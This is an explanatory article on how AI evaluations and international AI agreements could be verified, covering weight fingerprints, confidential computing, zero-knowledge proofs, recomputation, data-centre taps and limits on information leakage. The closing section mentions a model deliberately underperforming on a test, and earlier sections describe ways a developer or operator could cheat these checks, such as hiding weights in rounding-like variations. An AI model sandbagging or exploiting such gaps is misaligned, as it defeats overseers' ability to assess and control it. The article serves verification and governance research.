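A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short number that a standard formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a common formula, reduces a file of any size to 256 bits. Changing a single weight produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the weights from a fingerprint or to find a second file with the same one. A developer that has published its model's fingerprint therefore can't secretly swap in a less dangerous model for testing.

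A matching fingerprint, like a comparison of two warheads, shows only that two things are the same, not that customers are using the model that passed the test. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest checking that the weights and code tested match those in training or everyday use.

The model file a company runs often differs from the original, because many companies save money by compressing a model before they run it. Compression stores each weight in fewer bits, which gives the file a new fingerprint. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines this problem in models that people download. An outsider can prove that the compressed file came from the original by repeating the conversion and getting exactly the same result, but the comparison is reliable only if the producer discloses every input, including the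 software environment. A company with secret weights could instead do the conversion inside a protected computer that fingerprints both files.

Developers would also benefit from this kind of check, since it would reveal whether an employee or an intruder had altered a model. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes proving which version of a model is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Anthropic has promised to build a prototype that ties a model's answers to a particular set of weights.

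### Confidential computing

Encryption normally protects data while it is being stored or sent. A computer has to decrypt the data to use it, and whoever runs the computer can then read it. In confidential computing, the processor keeps everything in its memory encrypted with a temporary key, which it creates at the start and destroys at the end. The cloud company that owns the machine sees only scrambled data.

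As in chip location checks, the processor also holds a secret key that identifies it. It uses the key to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running, a step called attestation. The chip's manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone confirm the signature came from a genuine chip. An evaluator compares the fingerprint with that of the agreed software and sends the questions only if they match.

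Attestation identifies the software but does not make it safe. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) points out that a protected program can still send data over a network or write it to a disk. Both sides therefore need to examine the code, but the code that runs the model may be a trade secret. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts can use only operations from an approved list. The list would include adding two tables of numbers but not opening a network connection.

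*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August that Google had tried the method on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller commercial models. Google loaded the weights into a protected machine with one NVIDIA H100 chip. AVERI, a nonprofit that studies AI auditing, supplied prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. The prompts came from a reserve that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had never shown to any model. AVERI's staff decrypted and marked the answers, so they saw much more than a pass or fail result, though paying customers can also get answers from the model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the model with its own secret prompts.

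The evaluators mainly wanted to keep the questions out of Google's training data, where they could end up even by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of about half of the 31 models it examined.

In principle, a cloud provider and a chip manufacturer would have to conspire to break the protection. In this trial, Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model, and its own service signed and verified the attestation report. Google also kept some proprietary code because replacing it would have taken too much engineering work, and AVERI agreed to proceed without inspecting all of it. Trask and colleagues, half of whom work for Google, disclose these gaps. The trial is good evidence that the equipment works, but weaker evidence that it would stop a determined developer from reading the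 questions. It still went well beyond a 2024 demonstration by the British institute and Anthropic, which ran five questions on GPT-2, an old model with publicly available weights.

The protection adds little computing time. Trask and colleagues put the overhead below 5 percent. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports under 7 percent for a model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion. In the trials, legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing.

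Model size is a harder problem. The type of H100 chip Google used has 80 gigabytes of memory, while the weights of the largest models take up several terabytes. A two-terabyte model would fill at least 25 of these chips, and the connections between them would also need protection. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) calls it impractical to run a large model entirely this way. Current systems also offer limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the hardware, so someone has to guard the machine.

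### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, an evaluator does not have to trust a chip maker. The developer runs the model on its own computers and produces a mathematical proof that the answer came from the weights it committed to. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights. However, the developer sees the evaluator's questions, because it has to run the model on them.

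The main difficulty has been how long proofs take. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), the most efficient earlier system took roughly 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as a server took to process the prompt. Earlier systems also proved a simplified version of the calculation, using whole numbers instead of the decimals that real models use, so the answer an honest developer's model gave might not match the proof.

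Song's system proves only a random sample of the steps in the real calculation. For a model with 0.6 billion weights, tiny by current standards, generating one proof took 450 seconds on a graphics processor. Checking a proof is much quicker, and took about 10 milliseconds for one type.

If a developer faked half the steps, seven random checks would miss the fraud less than 1 percent of the time. Song uses 105 checks for each of three parts of the process, or 315 in total. The developer produces the proofs itself, so it could keep making new ones in private until the sample happened to include only honest steps. With 105 checks, the developer would almost certainly fail even after 18 billion billion attempts.

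With the same setting, a developer could skip just under half the computation, or replace just under half the words in every answer, and still pass. That is strict enough to catch a company that charges for one model and runs a cheaper one, but too lax for a safety test, where changing one sentence can turn a dangerous answer into a refusal. Lowering the threshold from half to a tenth would take 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times as much work, and a developer could still make small changes.

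Proofs can also reveal more than they should. Song's system hides the weights but not yet every feature of the model's architecture, and the mathematical argument that its fastest version reveals nothing else is incomplete. If rounding that depended on hidden numbers sometimes prevented an honest developer from producing a proof, an outsider could learn about those numbers by counting the failures. Song allows for rounding to prevent this, and found no false alarms in about 3.8 million checks of individual calculations.

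According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, researchers have narrowed the speed gap over the past two years, and real-time proofs for frontier models are increasingly plausible in the coming years.

### Repeating the computation

A simpler check is to run the model again on a second computer. The developer supplies the weights and the recorded questions, answers and settings, and the second computer reports whether its answers match the recorded ones. Repeating one request in every thousand would add about 0.1 percent to the computing bill.

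The answers may differ even if nobody has cheated, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them affects the result. For example, a machine that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 back to 100, so adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A model does billions of such additions, and a tiny difference can change which word it produces. Someone who cheated could therefore blame any mismatch on rounding.

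One earlier solution to rounding differences forced the computer to calculate in a consistent way, but slowed it by about 20 percent. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) finds that modern systems already give identical results if the checker knows the relevant settings. A developer that records those settings can no longer blame a mismatch on rounding, so the check either passes or fails. The settings include which requests the computer processed together, so the record may contain information about other customers.

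The second computer also holds a copy of the weights, which gives thieves another target. If the parties are rival governments, both have to trust that computer. Scher and Thiergart call shared computing of this kind "a tall order".

### When neither side trusts the other's chips

An American company and an American evaluator may both be willing to rely on NVIDIA. The Chinese government probably would not, and the US government would not rely on a Chinese chip. Two reports from July 2025 considered how such rivals could verify an agreement on AI.

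Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on 18 expert interviews and described six approaches for projects that use thousands of chips for months:

- security features inside the AI chips, including confidential computing;
- network taps that copy data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure things like power use, so inspectors can check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing;
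- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with employees;
- spying by national intelligence agencies.

These are called "layers" because a violator would have to get past all of them. If three layers each had an independent 30 percent chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one caught it would be about 66 percent. The benefit would shrink if the layers shared a weakness, such as an official who could bribe both the guards and the engineers.

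Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect cheaters could get around the chips, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblowing and interviews need little new technology and could start much sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal group.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could train large models across many small sites. They concluded that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. In their version of confidential computing, governments would install simple monitoring devices in data centres and build a separate data centre, verified by both sides, to analyse secret records without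 disclosing them. The system would therefore not rely on one side's claims about the hardware.

Two designs from 2026 are meant to work without chips that both sides must trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that all traffic between a data centre and the outside world passes through. A processor computes fingerprints of this traffic and sends only those to the verifier. A piece of glass splits the light in the cable, so the operator gets a copy of everything the verifier receives and can confirm that it contains only fingerprints.

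The device also overwrites parts of the traffic that could carry hidden messages, using random numbers that neither side controls. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines them. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

Later, the verifier picks some fingerprints and asks the operator for the data behind them. The operator can't invent new data, because the fingerprints would not match. The operator feeds the data into a secure facility, which repeats the work and reports only whether the work complied with the rules. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. About 223 checks would give the 20 percent chance that deterred the cheat in the earlier example.

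This comes close to the "filterability" that Daley wanted, because the operator can see what the verifier collects. The largest remaining gap is that a dishonest operator could hide information in the model's answers, using small variations that look like rounding. In the worst case, an operator could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a 200,000-chip cluster this way in under three days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would close most of this gap. The tap would also miss secret work whose results never left the building.

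Nobody has yet tested the full device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Cankaya's working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a larger system that includes such taps. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Confidential data would stay inside the monitored site and would not leave even in encrypted form. Separate computers from different suppliers would repeat the analysis and compare results, and zero-knowledge proofs could later be an alternative. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent.

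The design reduces the need to trust chips by relying more on people. Guards, cameras and inspectors would have to make sure that nobody rewired the taps or carried in a transmitter. The two governments would also need a procedure for mismatches, since a single mismatch might come from cheating or from a stray error in a computer's memory. Cankaya presents the paper as a draft and asks specialists to find its mistakes.

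### How much a few answers can reveal

A pass-or-fail result reveals at most one bit of information, so 50 runs reveal at most 50 bits through their results. A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits, so nobody could copy it from these results.

But limiting the number of answers protects a large secret much better than a small one, because a secret can be as small as one bit. For example, a rival could learn whether a developer had trained its model on a particular database from a single yes-or-no answer.

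*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a system that limits how much an outsider can learn about a company's files. An AI auditor in a protected computer reads the files and answers the outsider's questions with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits, so 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits, which is far too little to reconstruct a large program. But 40 yes-or-no answers could pick out one item from a list of about a trillion, so a questioner could still learn a name or a price. The limit also applies only to a single session, so a company that allowed ten sessions could reveal ten times as much.

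Rowstron tried the system on 21 sets of code from published computer science papers, treating the code as private. The auditor checked five general properties, such as whether the code implemented the system the paper described, and could tell the right code from the wrong code. The more capable version sent some of the material to an outside company's AI model, so the owner had to trust that company too.

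Checks can leak information through timing and power use as well as through their results. If the time a test takes could have any of 16 distinguishable values, depending on what the model is doing, timing could reveal another four bits per run, and 50 runs could reveal 250 bits instead of 50. Rowstron suggests always waiting a fixed time before answering, such as 20 minutes, but did not implement this. Power use can also depend on what a computer is doing. Coarse power readings reveal less than detailed ones but are less useful to an inspector.

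Limiting how many questions an evaluator can ask also limits what the evaluator can conclude. If a model fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so an evaluator who sees no failures in n trials can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate the evaluator can rule out |
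|---|---|
| 50 | About 6% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| 3 million | About one in a million |

A model with a 1 percent failure rate would help with 10,000 out of a million dangerous requests. Some properties need even more data to check. *The Verification Tax* (2026) considers a medical AI system whose confidence in its diagnoses should match how often it is right. Checking this to within two percentage points for ten groups of patients would take 1.25 million labelled examples under the paper's assumptions, but only about 700,000 medical images were available.

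An evaluator can avoid part of the conflict by running all 300 trials inside the protected computer and releasing only whether the model passed every one. A pass still rules out a 1 percent failure rate, while revealing only one bit. If the model fails, the evaluator learns very little. A model that fails one time in a thousand would fail the overall test about 26 percent of the time, and its result would look the same as that of a model that fails constantly. To distinguish them, the evaluator would need more information, which the developer would have to agree to release.

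The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred rewordings of the same question are closer to one trial than to 300.

### Tests that need an outside judgement

A computer can mark a model's answers to a multiple-choice exam, but judging whether its instructions would help someone make a weapon may take a biologist. In October 2026, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız proved in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that zero-knowledge proofs cannot, in general, cover checks that depend on a person, an experiment or some other outside source.

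One example is a drug company that wants to prove to a buyer that a secret molecule works. The buyer needs a sample to test it, but anyone with a sample can work out the structure.

A simplified version of the proof uses numbered molecules and tests with random results. If there are 1,024 molecules and each has a 50 percent chance of passing each of ten tests, there is about a 37 percent chance that no molecule passes all ten. Suppose a company claims to have one that does. If it is bluffing, it can pick any molecule, invent ten passes, and send exactly the messages an honest company would send. To expose the bluff, the buyer must look up that molecule's real results, which requires finding out which molecule it is. The buyer could test all 1,024 molecules, but the full proof uses far too many for that.

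The result holds even if the buyer has much more time than the original check would take. It also applies to "debate", a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge.

Chiesa and colleagues also found a way around the problem, in which the laboratory adds a digital signature to each test result. The company can then prove that it holds signed passes for its molecule without revealing which molecule it is. Similarly, a biologist could sign a verdict on each of a model's answers, and the developer could prove that all 300 verdicts were "safe". But this still requires trusting outsiders, because the laboratory sees the molecule and the biologist sees the answers. Both have to keep the secret, judge honestly and protect their signing keys.

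The proof does not rule out private checks that a computer can do alone, such as marking the exam. It also covers only methods that work for every possible outside source, so some experiments may still allow a private check.

### A valid proof of a poor test

All these methods can show that a certain model took a certain test and got a certain result, but not that the test was any good. If the biosecurity group's 300 questions were too easy or missed the most dangerous subjects, the computer would still issue a valid certificate. A model that deliberately underperformed would also get a genuine record of its low score.

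*Position* (2026), a paper on AI assurance, argues that governments are starting to demand evidence about deception and hidden objectives that existing test methods were not designed to provide. Scher and Thiergart likewise warn that the science of evaluation is at an early stage and that many important properties may remain hard to check even if engineers solve the security problems. Baker and colleagues make the same distinction for treaties, where a government could verify perfectly that a model scored below an agreed limit and still be wrong about whether the limit made anyone safer.

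Secrecy makes a poor test harder to notice. In an ordinary evaluation, other scientists can read the questions and object to them. When both the questions and the model are secret, readers have to trust that the evaluator chose good questions. The evaluator could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions before the test, then publish the questions themselves after it stops using them. Critics could then judge the test, although probably after the developer had released the model.

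In an ordinary test, an evaluator can follow up on a strange answer with a new question. But the system that Trask and colleagues describe requires both sides to approve any code before it runs, so if the evaluator needs new software to investigate, the developer can refuse to approve it.
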